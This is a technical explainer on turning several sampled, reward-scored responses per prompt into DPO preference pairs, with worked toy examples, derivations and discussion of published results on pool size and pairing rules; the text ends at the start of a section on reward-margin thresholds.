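# Constructing preference pairs from several sampled responses per prompt

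## From sampled answers to training pairs: the background

After a language model has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers, a further stage of training, called preference tuning, shifts it toward the answers people prefer. This stage uses preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two responses, a "chosen" one that ranked higher and a "rejected" one that ranked lower. Human annotators used to supply the rankings. In a cheaper method that is now common, the model itself writes several answers to each prompt, a second model scores them, and the trainer builds pairs from the scores.

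Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. The language model generates n responses to each prompt, and a reward model, a network that rates a response's quality with a single number, scores each one. The highest-scored response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scored becomes the rejected one. The language model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss function for pairs. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) did this with five responses per prompt, scored by PairRM, an off-the-shelf ranking model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends a similar loop (generate, label, train, repeat) for RPO, a method related to DPO that adds a likelihood term to keep the model from collapsing.

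*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the DPO loss for a setting where a person picks the better of two responses to each prompt. This gives one pair per prompt, so the choice of pairs hardly arises. With eight responses there are 28 possible pairs, and somebody has to decide which of them to use.

### A pool of eight responses

Suppose a model has answered one prompt eight times and a reward model has scored each response as shown below. The scores are invented. The eight responses form the pool.

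| Response | Reward | Standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +1.38 |
| B | 1.6 | +0.90 |
| C | 1.2 | +0.43 |
| D | 1.0 | +0.19 |
| E | 0.9 | +0.07 |
| F | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| G | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| H | −1.0 | −2.18 |

The mean is 0.84, and the standard deviation (dividing by eight, not seven) also happens to be 0.84. F and G tie. H is a low outlier, perhaps an answer that broke off halfway, and including it widens the span of scores from 1.5 to 3.0. Xiao and colleagues fit a normal curve to the rewards of each prompt's responses, with a separate mean and standard deviation per prompt, but they note that in practice scores are often skewed or clustered.

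### Why the model trains on its own answers

In the literature, the policy is the language model being trained, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of one response. On-policy responses are sampled from the current policy or from the checkpoint about to be trained. Off-policy responses come from other sources, such as another model, human writers, or an old public dataset.

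Off-policy pairs can consist of two responses that the policy would almost never write. Training on them adjusts the probabilities of text that hardly matters, without directly controlling what happens to the responses the policy usually writes. Rafailov and colleagues tried to reduce a related mismatch. When the model that produced the responses in a public preference dataset was unavailable, they first fine-tuned their starting model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data.

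*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on small bandit problems (one-step choices with known rewards), synthetic language tasks and two full-scale preference datasets. Methods that sampled on-policy, or that pushed down the likelihood of bad responses, generally beat methods that only imitated good ones. The gap mattered most when the starting model rarely produced high-reward responses. When it produced them often, offline imitation could do well enough.

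Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. "Coverage" here means how well the responses that a policy samples represent those of the target policy. Each round of on-policy training moves the policy nearer to the target, so the next round's samples are more informative. In their idealized setting, the on-policy learner needs a number of samples proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, while any learner restricted to samples from the initial policy needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. At an error of 0.01, the two factors are about 4.6 and 10,000, constants aside. The theorem covers a simple class of policies, but their experiment was consistent with it. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarize text, with two responses per prompt,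 either for five rounds on fresh samples or for five passes over the first round's data. Across five runs of each, training on fresh samples brought large gains, while reusing the first round's data stopped helping early and then made the model worse.

Sampling new responses during training costs money, so practitioners often compromise. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating one batch before training begins and, if needed, mixing it with older off-policy data. Meng and colleagues also sampled in a single pass, and they call their setup only "closer to" on-policy. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier findings that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable.

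### From preferences to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, connects scores to preferences. It makes the probability that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

On the toy pool, A beats H with probability 0.95, A beats B with probability 0.60, and D beats E with probability 0.52. F and G are equally likely to win. These probabilities hold only if the scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, and a real reward model's scores may not be. For example, Kim and colleagues multiplied the score differences of ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, by 100 before applying $\sigma$.

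Training should raise the expected reward without letting the policy wander. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model that is usually the result of supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it (zero means the two are identical), and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety, since maximizing reward alone would make the policy collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

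This objective has an exact solution, the KL-optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential of the reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the eight toy responses were the only possible ones and the reference model assigned them equal probability, then at $\beta = 1$ A would get 30% of the probability, B 20% and H 1.5%. At $\beta = 0.5$, A would get 50% and H about 0.1%. The worst answer's probability never reaches zero, and the second-best answer keeps a good share.

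Some iterative recipes replace the reference model with the latest checkpoint after each round, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) does in its experiments. Kim and colleagues object that the exponential factors then multiply. Two perfect rounds at $\beta = 1$ would give the toy policy the same probabilities as one round at $\beta = 0.5$, and enough rounds would put all the probability on A.

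For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. (A trainer can still approximate samples from the optimum, by accepting each candidate with a probability that rises with its reward.) DPO gets round the sum with algebra. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

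The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a language model can report. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters that make the observed preferences most likely, and the result is the DPO loss. With $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ for the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's, it reads:

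$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the implicit margin, $\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$, where $\hat r_\theta = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is a different thing from the reward margin, which is the gap between the two scores from the outside reward model. The gradient makes the mechanics plain:

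$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A gradient descent step on the DPO loss pushes toward a higher likelihood for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The gradient includes a weight between 0 and 1, which is large when the policy orders the pair wrongly and small when it orders the pair correctly by a wide implicit margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

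### What the loss leaves out

The reward model's scores determine which response is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, but the reward margin does not appear in these formulas. At the first training step the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit margin is zero. Every pair therefore has a loss of 0.693 and a weight of one half, whether the rewards differ by three points, as for A and H, or by a tenth of a point, as for D and E.

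The usual pipeline sorts responses by score, so D beats E every time, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the policy drives them further apart. Drawing the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model would lessen the problem, because D would lose to E about 47% of the time and, over many draws, the average loss would be lowest at the correct small margin. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-optimal policy would shift the odds of D over E by a factor of 2.7 and the odds of A over H by a factor of $e^{30}$, but sorted labels don't record that difference.

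Other losses use the size of the reward gap. Kim and colleagues describe a family called reward distillation, in which the policy's implicit margin has to match the reward difference. SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, has a margin term, but it is the same constant for every pair.

With DPO, then, the trainer influences the model by choosing the pairs. Using one pair from the toy pool leaves six of the eight responses out of the loss. How often a response appears also matters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs a case with three responses and two types of people who disagree about them. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, although the optimal policy stays the same. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) reports a synthetic test, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, in which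 DPO moved the best response to last place and lowered the average reward to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO ranked the best response first and the average reward reached 1.17.

Both examples break an assumption on purpose, the first by mixing people with opposed tastes and the second by using a policy that cannot represent the true rewards. If every assumption held and data were unlimited, the frequencies would not affect the result. Real training has limited data and sorted labels, so there is little reason to expect this. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) prove in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that even when the assumptions hold, with a finite budget of labels the choice of pairs governs how far the final policy falls short of the optimum.

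Anyone holding the eight scored responses therefore has several things to settle:

- whether to pair A with H, or to pass over the outlier and reject something more ordinary
- how large a reward margin a pair needs before it is worth training on
- what to do with F and G, and with a prompt whose responses all score the same
- whether to train on one pair or on all 27 that have a winner
- whether to use the pool as it came or to resample it toward the KL-optimal policy
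- whether the texts themselves (how alike they are, how much a comparison would teach) should count alongside the scores.

Each choice can also change how long the trained model's answers are and how steadily the training runs.

### How experimenters measure success

The most common benchmark is AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. The trained model and a fixed baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge model, also GPT-4 Turbo, then estimates the probability that the trained model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

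Judges tend to favour long answers, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how much this can distort the raw win rate. The baseline model scored 22.9% against itself when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. They correct for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate at equal length. With this correction, the same two prompts gave 41.9% and 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is partial, since *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win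 rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length.

Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts, mostly technical, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. The judge compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4, in both orders, and rates the pair on a five-point scale. A Bradley-Terry fit then converts these verdicts into a win rate. The standard version does not correct for length, but Li and colleagues also offer one that controls for length and formatting.

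Small differences on either benchmark may be noise. If each prompt were an independent coin toss, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points with 805 prompts and 2.2 points with 500, not including variation between training runs.

The easiest measure needs no benchmark. The reward model that scored the training pool also scores the trained model's new answers, and the experimenter counts how often they beat the old model's. This win rate is the measure most likely to mislead. Suppose half a point of A's 2.0 score comes from a confident tone that the reward model overrates. Every pair with A as the chosen response then teaches the model some of that tone. The trained model uses more of it, the same reward model rewards it again, and the win rate rises whether or not the answers are better for readers. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI annotator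 can lead to overfitting, and they reported their summarization results using both the training reward and the verdicts of a separate judge, GPT-5 mini.

A separate judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the training judge. If both favor length or certain formatting, neither will catch the bias. Human votes are a better check, but few experimenters can afford them. The best model of Meng and colleagues, with nine billion parameters, had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 55.0% for a GPT-4 Turbo model. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote, it ranked 25th, up from 36th for its starting model. The improvement was real, but the rank was lower than a 17-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo would suggest.

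## Taking the best and the worst answer

The usual rule pairs the best response with the worst. It has no threshold to tune and yields one pair per prompt. In the toy pool, it pairs A with H, which gives a reward margin of 3.0.

Taking the best and worst answers also protects against errors in the scores. Suppose the reward model's score for each response has a random error of about half a point. The model would then put D and E in the wrong order about 44% of the time, and A and H almost never. If a trainer uses only one pair per prompt, the pair with the largest score gap is the most likely to be labeled correctly.

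### Recipes with five and eight samples

Meng and colleagues built their pools of five by sampling responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, at a temperature of 0.8 (a higher temperature makes the sampling more varied). They later replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, DPO on the PairRM pairs raised the length-controlled win rate from 26.0% to 40.3%. With ArmoRM it reached 48.2%. The pool size and the pairing rule were the same both times, so the additional gain of about eight points came from the better scorer.

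*RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a recipe with three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. The current model answers every prompt eight times, four times at a temperature of 1.0 and four times at 0.7 (another passage gives 16 responses per prompt). A reward model ranks the answers, and the best and the worst become the pair. If the two are identical, the pair is dropped. DPO continues from the latest checkpoint, but the reference model is always the original fine-tuned one.

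*RLHF Workflow* bases its argument for the rule on the theory of exploration, in which a comparison is most informative when the two responses differ in ways that earlier data has not covered. A simple linear reward has a formula for the remaining uncertainty in a given direction, but a language model does not. The practical substitute is to make the two sources of responses as different as possible while keeping both near the current policy. Best-of-8 and worst-of-8 sampling does this, with a KL divergence from the policy of at most about 1.2 for each. The substitute is loose, because two responses can have very different scores for a reason the model has already learned.

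The length-controlled win rate in this experiment rose from 10.2% for the fine-tuned model to 31.3% after three rounds. DPO on a fixed offline dataset reached 22.5%. The two runs used responses from different sources and also paired them differently, so the nine-point lead can't be credited to the pairing rule.

### How far apart the extremes lie

A larger pool has a better best response and a worse worst one. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, it is possible to work out by how much. Measure rewards in standard deviations from the mean, and write $\varphi$ for the normal density and $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a single draw falls below $z$. A particular response is the best of $N$, with score $z$, if it lands at $z$ and the other $N-1$ all land below. Any of the $N$ responses could be that one, so the expected best score is

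$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } N] = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz .$$

For $N=2$, the right-hand side equals $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56. For larger pools, the integral has to be computed numerically or looked up in a table. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the expected worst score is the negative of the expected best, so the expected gap between them is twice the expected best. The gap is about 1.1 standard deviations for two responses, 2.3 for five, 2.8 for eight and 5.5 for 200. It grows slowly, and doubling the pool from 200 to 400 adds less than half a standard deviation.

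In the toy pool, A is 1.38 standard deviations above the mean, very close to the 1.42 expected for the best of eight normal draws. H is 2.18 below the mean, much lower than the worst of eight would usually be. Real pools can be lopsided in this way, and the formula doesn't account for that.

### What happened with larger pools

The chosen response improves as the pool grows, and Xiao and colleagues tested whether the trained model improves too. They used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each fine-tuned on public chat data, and their developers' own chat versions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Following Meng and colleagues, they used UltraFeedback prompts, ArmoRM scores and a sampling temperature of 0.8. They trained with DPO for one epoch and increased the pool from 5 responses per prompt to 200, or to 400 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

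The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct under the best-versus-worst rule, next to the gap expected if rewards were normally distributed. The third column is an approximation that Xiao and colleagues use in their analysis.

| Pool size | Expected gap (standard deviations) | Gap according to $2\sqrt{2\log N}$ | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 23.75 |
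| 2 | 1.13 | 2.35 | 31.86 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 3.59 | 45.23 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 4.90 | 46.88 |
| 60 | 4.64 | 5.72 | 42.98 |
| 200 | 5.49 | 6.51 | 43.11 |
| 400 | 5.94 | 6.92 | 42.01 |

Sampling five responses per prompt gave a far better model than sampling two. Sampling more than five barely improved the model further, and somewhere between 20 and 60 responses the result got worse. The raw win rate also fell, from 47.86% with five responses to 42.04% with 400.

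The decline is probably real, because the three larger pools all ended between 42.0 and 43.2 and both smaller ones ended above 45. The individual changes are less certain. Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for AlpacaEval 2 win rates in this range, not counting differences between training runs. The difference between two models would then have a standard deviation of about two points, perhaps less because both answer the same prompts. The rise from 45.23 to 46.88 could easily be noise, and the fall to 42.98 is only about twice the expected error. The decline looks more like a single drop than a steady one, since the win rate hardly changes between 60 and 400 responses even though the expected gap grows by another 1.3 standard deviations.

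The results for the other models were less clear. Xiao and colleagues report that the fine-tuned Llama model fluctuated without improving, the fine-tuned Mistral model behaved similarly, and Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before it declined. The fine-tuned Mistral model made nearly all of its gain with two responses, rising from 6.90% to 15.12%, and reached only 16.03% with five.

The rule also did poorly with SimPO's loss, which differs from DPO's. Xiao and colleagues used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on best-versus-worst pairs from 400 responses and got 44.6%, against the 53.7% that Meng and colleagues had published for five. The drop was much smaller on Arena-Hard, where DPO scored 34.5% with 400 responses, against a published 35.2% with five. These comparisons are between two teams' training runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

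### Twenty-one pairings

To find out whether the highest-scored or lowest-scored responses caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues used 200 responses per prompt and selected those with rewards nearest to seven values: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They formed all 21 possible pairings of these seven positions, with the higher-scored response as the chosen one. They then built a dataset for each pairing and trained all four models on each dataset, producing 84 trained models.

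A pool has to be large for these positions to correspond to different responses. In the toy pool, the mean minus two standard deviations is −0.85, and the nearest response is H, which is also the worst. Similarly, A is both the best response and the one nearest to the mean plus two standard deviations. The seven positions correspond to only five different responses, with F and G tied for one place. In a normally distributed pool of 400, about nine responses lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so the response nearest that point is seldom the worst one.

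In most cases, the best pairs combined a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected response two below it. Pairs with a small margin did badly. With the chosen response at plus two, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18% when the rejected response was at minus two, but only 34.63% when it was at plus one. No pairing made any model worse than it was before DPO.

Xiao and colleagues then repeated 11 of the pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt. These are the length-controlled win rates:

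| Rejected response | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: mean + 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| Mean − 2 standard deviations | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| Mean − 1 | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| Mean | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| Mean + 1 | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| Mean + 2 | 28.42 | – |

With the best response as the chosen one, rejecting a response at minus two instead of the worst one raised the win rate by seven points, well beyond the likely noise. In that setting, rejecting a response at minus two, at minus one or at the mean gave results within a point of each other. With plus two as the chosen one, the win rate fell by almost four points over the same range. In both columns, the win rate was lowest when the rejected response was the very worst or nearly as good as the chosen one. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that the position at minus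 two is crucial.

Two entries in the table separate the size of the gap from the choice of rejected response. For normal rewards, the best of 400 lies about 2.97 standard deviations above the mean. Pairing it with minus two gives an expected gap of 4.97. Pairing plus two with the worst of 400 gives the same gap, since the arrangement is a mirror image. The win rates were 49.09% and 39.35%. A rule that only limited the reward margin would treat these pairs alike, and yet they are almost ten points apart. (If the low tail is longer than a normal curve allows, the gap in the worse pairing is really wider, and the comparison is less clean.)

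The chosen response mattered less at this level. Moving it from plus two to the best of 400 made the result slightly worse in one row and slightly better in another, and left it unchanged in a third. With 200 responses, the two choices gave 48.18% and 48.12%. Plus two is roughly the expected position of the best of 27 responses, so in these results the remaining few hundred seem to add little beyond making the positions easier to find.

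### Best of N against worst of five

Xiao and colleagues propose a simpler rule based on these results. The trainer samples N responses. The best of all N becomes the chosen response, and the worst of just five of them becomes the rejected one. As N grows, the chosen response keeps improving while the rejected one stays equally bad. When N is five, this is the ordinary best-versus-worst rule.

All four models improved as the pool grew from 5 to 200 responses, although the gains shrank and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got slightly worse between 100 and 200. When Xiao and colleagues scored the responses with a different reward model, Skywork, performance rose and then levelled off. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 75.1% before training, 76.9% after training with five responses and 77.3% with 200.

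The stated reason for taking the worst of five responses is that it approximates the response two standard deviations below the mean when the pool is too small to estimate a normal curve. The approximation is poor, because the worst of five lies on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and falls below minus two in only about 11% of pools. It would take about 27 responses for the worst to lie at minus two on average. The rule probably works because the rejected response's exact position doesn't matter much when the chosen response is the best of the pool. With 400 responses, pairing the best response with one at minus one worked almost as well as pairing it with one at minus two.

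The rule changes little in a small pool. If a trainer picks five of the eight toy responses at random and rejects the worst of the five, H is rejected with probability 5/8. In a pool of 400, the worst response is among the five only about once in 80 prompts.

A large pool also improves only modestly on a well-tuned small one. In their comparison with Meng and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues report 49.1% for their own method with 400 responses. Meng and colleagues had reached 48.2% with best-versus-worst pairs from five responses, using the same starting model, reward model and source of prompts. The difference of 0.9 points is smaller than the noise, and the larger pool required 80 times as much sampling. The larger pool leads by slightly more on raw win rate (50.2% against 47.5%) and Arena-Hard (37.3% against 35.2%). The 49.1% and 50.2% figures match the pairing of the best response with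 minus two in the table above, so they seem to belong to that pairing and not to the worst-of-five rule.

This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of the larger pool. Xiao and colleagues measured the untrained model at 23.75% and Meng and colleagues at 26.0%, so part of the difference between the teams' results existed before training. The teams also used different temperatures for the test answers (0.8 and 0.9). Within the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, going from five responses with the ordinary rule to 400 with minus two raised the win rate by 3.9 points. This is a better estimate of the benefit of the extra sampling, and it is about half of what Meng and colleagues gained by changing the reward model.

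### Why the worst answer might do harm

Xiao and colleagues explain the decline as overfitting to outliers. Their evidence is the training loss on six datasets that all used the best response as the chosen one. When the rejected response was at plus two, the loss barely fell, which they took to mean that the model could not tell the two responses apart. The loss went lower as the rejected response got worse, and it was lowest for best-versus-worst pairs, although those did not produce the best model. When they kept the best-versus-worst rule and increased the pool from 5 to 400 responses, the loss again went lower, but without a matching rise in win rate.

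If the answers' scores are normally distributed, the expected best and worst of N samples are roughly $\mu \pm \sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ for large N, so the gap between them grows like $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. When the gap is large, the logistic loss is nearly flat and the model learns almost nothing from the pair.

The argument has two problems. First, the approximation is meant for large pools and overstates the gap in small ones. For five responses it gives 3.6 standard deviations when the true value is 2.3, and even for 400 it is about 17% too high. It therefore understates how much the gap grows between a small pool and a large one. Second, and more seriously, the gap is the reward margin, which does not appear in DPO's loss. A pair with a wide reward margin can flatten the loss only if the policy learns to separate the two responses quickly.

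The loss curves suggest that the policy learns quickly. But a low training loss is weak evidence of overfitting here, because training lasted one epoch, so the recorded loss was for pairs the model had not yet trained on. The low loss therefore means that what the model had learned carried over to new prompts. It had learned to recognize the worst of 400 answers, which apparently did not help much on AlpacaEval 2.

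This suggests a different reading of the outlier explanation. The policy writes a response as bad as the worst of 400 only about once in 400 tries. If that response is broken (cut off, repeating itself, or in the wrong language), a model can learn to avoid it without learning what separates a good answer from a mediocre one. If 2% of all answers were broken in this way, a pool of five would contain a broken answer about 10% of the time, a pool of 20 about 33%, a pool of 60 about 70% and a pool of 200 about 98%. The share of pairs with a broken answer would climb steeply between 20 and 60 and then have little room left to grow, much like the single step in the win rates. The 2% is invented, but the idea is easy to check by reading a few hundred of the lowest-scored responses.

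A test with more extreme positions fits this reading. Xiao and colleagues tried rejecting responses at three and four standard deviations below the mean, from pools of 200, and got 44.10% and 43.61%. Rejecting the worst response gave 43.11%, and rejecting the one at minus two gave 48.12%. A normally distributed pool of 200 contains a response below minus three only about a quarter of the time, so in most pools minus three, minus four and the minimum should all select the same response. The sharp drop just beyond minus two is easier to explain if the lowest few percent of answers are of a different kind than if quality declines smoothly along a normal curve.

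Training settings could also be responsible for the decline. Xiao and colleagues list one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ for each model. Meng and colleagues tried four learning rates for every loss function they compared, and three values of $\beta$ for DPO. They found that the learning rate had a large effect on the results and that the best value differed between loss functions. Pairs that are easy to separate may need a lower learning rate, a higher $\beta$ or an earlier stop. If so, changing these settings could reverse part of the decline without changing the pairs.

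Errors in the reward model are a less likely cause, at least at the top of the pool. In a larger pool, the highest-scoring answer is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates, and training on such answers would make a model worse. But the best of 400 responses worked well as the chosen response when the rejected one was ordinary.

### Does the rejected response matter much at all?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* uses theory and experiments to argue that the results of training depend largely on the quality of the chosen response, and that a wide gap between the chosen and rejected responses helps mainly because the chosen response then tends to be better. This would explain why small pools work well, since going from two responses to five improves the chosen response a good deal.

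The theory concerns the policy at which the DPO loss is lowest. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of the rejected ones, and assume that the two are drawn independently. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the data contains $a$ as the winner in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ as the winner in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. A logistic loss is lowest when the implicit margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between these two. Solving for the policy gives

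$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The formula has the same form as the KL-optimal policy, with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ in place of the reward, so the way the pairs are built acts as the reward function. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses are plain samples from the reference model, the trained policy equals $\pi_w$ and does exactly as well as the chosen responses. The paper adds that two sets of rejected responses that differ only where chosen responses are rare lead to similar policies. It cites an earlier comparison in which rejecting a random response did about as well as rejecting the worst.

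That last step doesn't carry over to best-versus-worst pairs from pools of different sizes. Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score below $y$. Relative to the model's own distribution, the best of N has density $N u^{N-1}$ and the worst has density $N(1-u)^{N-1}$, so the ratio is

$$\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l} = \left(\frac{u}{1-u}\right)^{N-1}.$$

The ratio for an answer that beats three quarters of the others is 2,187 times as large as for one in the middle when N is 8, and about $10^{95}$ times as large when N is 200. The exponent $1/\beta$ then makes the gap larger still. No real training run gets near such a target, and the independence assumption is also questionable, since the best response never scores below the worst one from the same pool. The calculation still shows that the optimum depends heavily on how the rejected response is picked, though experiments are needed to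 tell whether this matters in practice.

A related theorem covers the case where the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current policy. Early in training, the weight on each pair is about one half, so the gradient is about half the log-probability gradient of the chosen response minus half that of the rejected one. The rejected term averages to zero over the policy's own samples because the probabilities always sum to one. To a first approximation, this leaves ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a small KL penalty. On UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. On prompts from Open Assistant 2, a smaller public dataset, the two scored 19.0% and 18.7%.

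The cancellation requires ordinary samples. The worst of N responses is a selected sample, so its average push isn't zero, and it gets further from an ordinary sample as N grows. Rejecting the worst of five therefore stays closer to the theorem's case than rejecting the worst of 400.

### Varying one side of the pair at a time

For its main experiments, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* gave each prompt five responses, labelled best, high, medium, low and worst according to the Skywork reward model. The starting model was an eight-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned by the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the responses came from other models, so the data was largely off-policy. Each figure is the length-controlled win rate averaged over three training runs.

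| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

The choice of chosen response affects the result more than the choice of rejected response. With the worst response always rejected, changing the chosen response from a low-ranked response to the best one added 10.7 points on UltraFeedback and 5.7 on Open Assistant 2. With the best response always chosen, changing the rejected response changed the result by 2.9 and 1.7 points, respectively.

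The choice of rejected response still has some effect. The paper finds no consistent trend when the rejected response varies, which is a fair summary of all its benchmarks taken together. But on UltraFeedback the length-controlled win rate falls at each step as the rejected response gets better, and pairing the best response with the worst gives the highest score on both datasets. This doesn't contradict Xiao and colleagues, because the worst of five responses from assorted models is likely to be an ordinary bad answer, and their own results with five responses were also good.

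A further experiment was designed to separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the gap. With the gap held nearly constant, better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Wider gaps added 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the chosen responses in those comparisons were also somewhat better, by 0.6 and 1.4 on the reward model's scale, so the gains can't be attributed to the gap alone. The cleanest test kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8, gains small enough that they are hard to tell from noise.

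The source of the rejected response made a larger difference than its score. When 10% of the data used rejected responses sampled from the model itself, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen responses, and from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. The 4.9-point gain with good chosen responses exceeds the 2.9-point range between the rejected tiers on UltraFeedback. Trainers who sample the entire pool from the model, as Meng and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues did, already have this advantage.

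For the toy pool, both lines of evidence support choosing A. The case for rejecting H is weaker. If H is merely a poor answer, rejecting it does no harm and may help slightly. If H broke off halfway and the model rarely does that, the model would probably learn more from rejecting F or G, with a margin of 1.5 instead of 3.0.

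## Reward-margin thresholds

Pairing the best response with the worst produces a pair for every prompt, even when all the sampled responses are about equally good. A reward-margin threshold drops pairs whose rewards are too close. It also allows several pairs per prompt, because any two responses can be paired if their rewards differ enough.

### Why narrow margins are noisy

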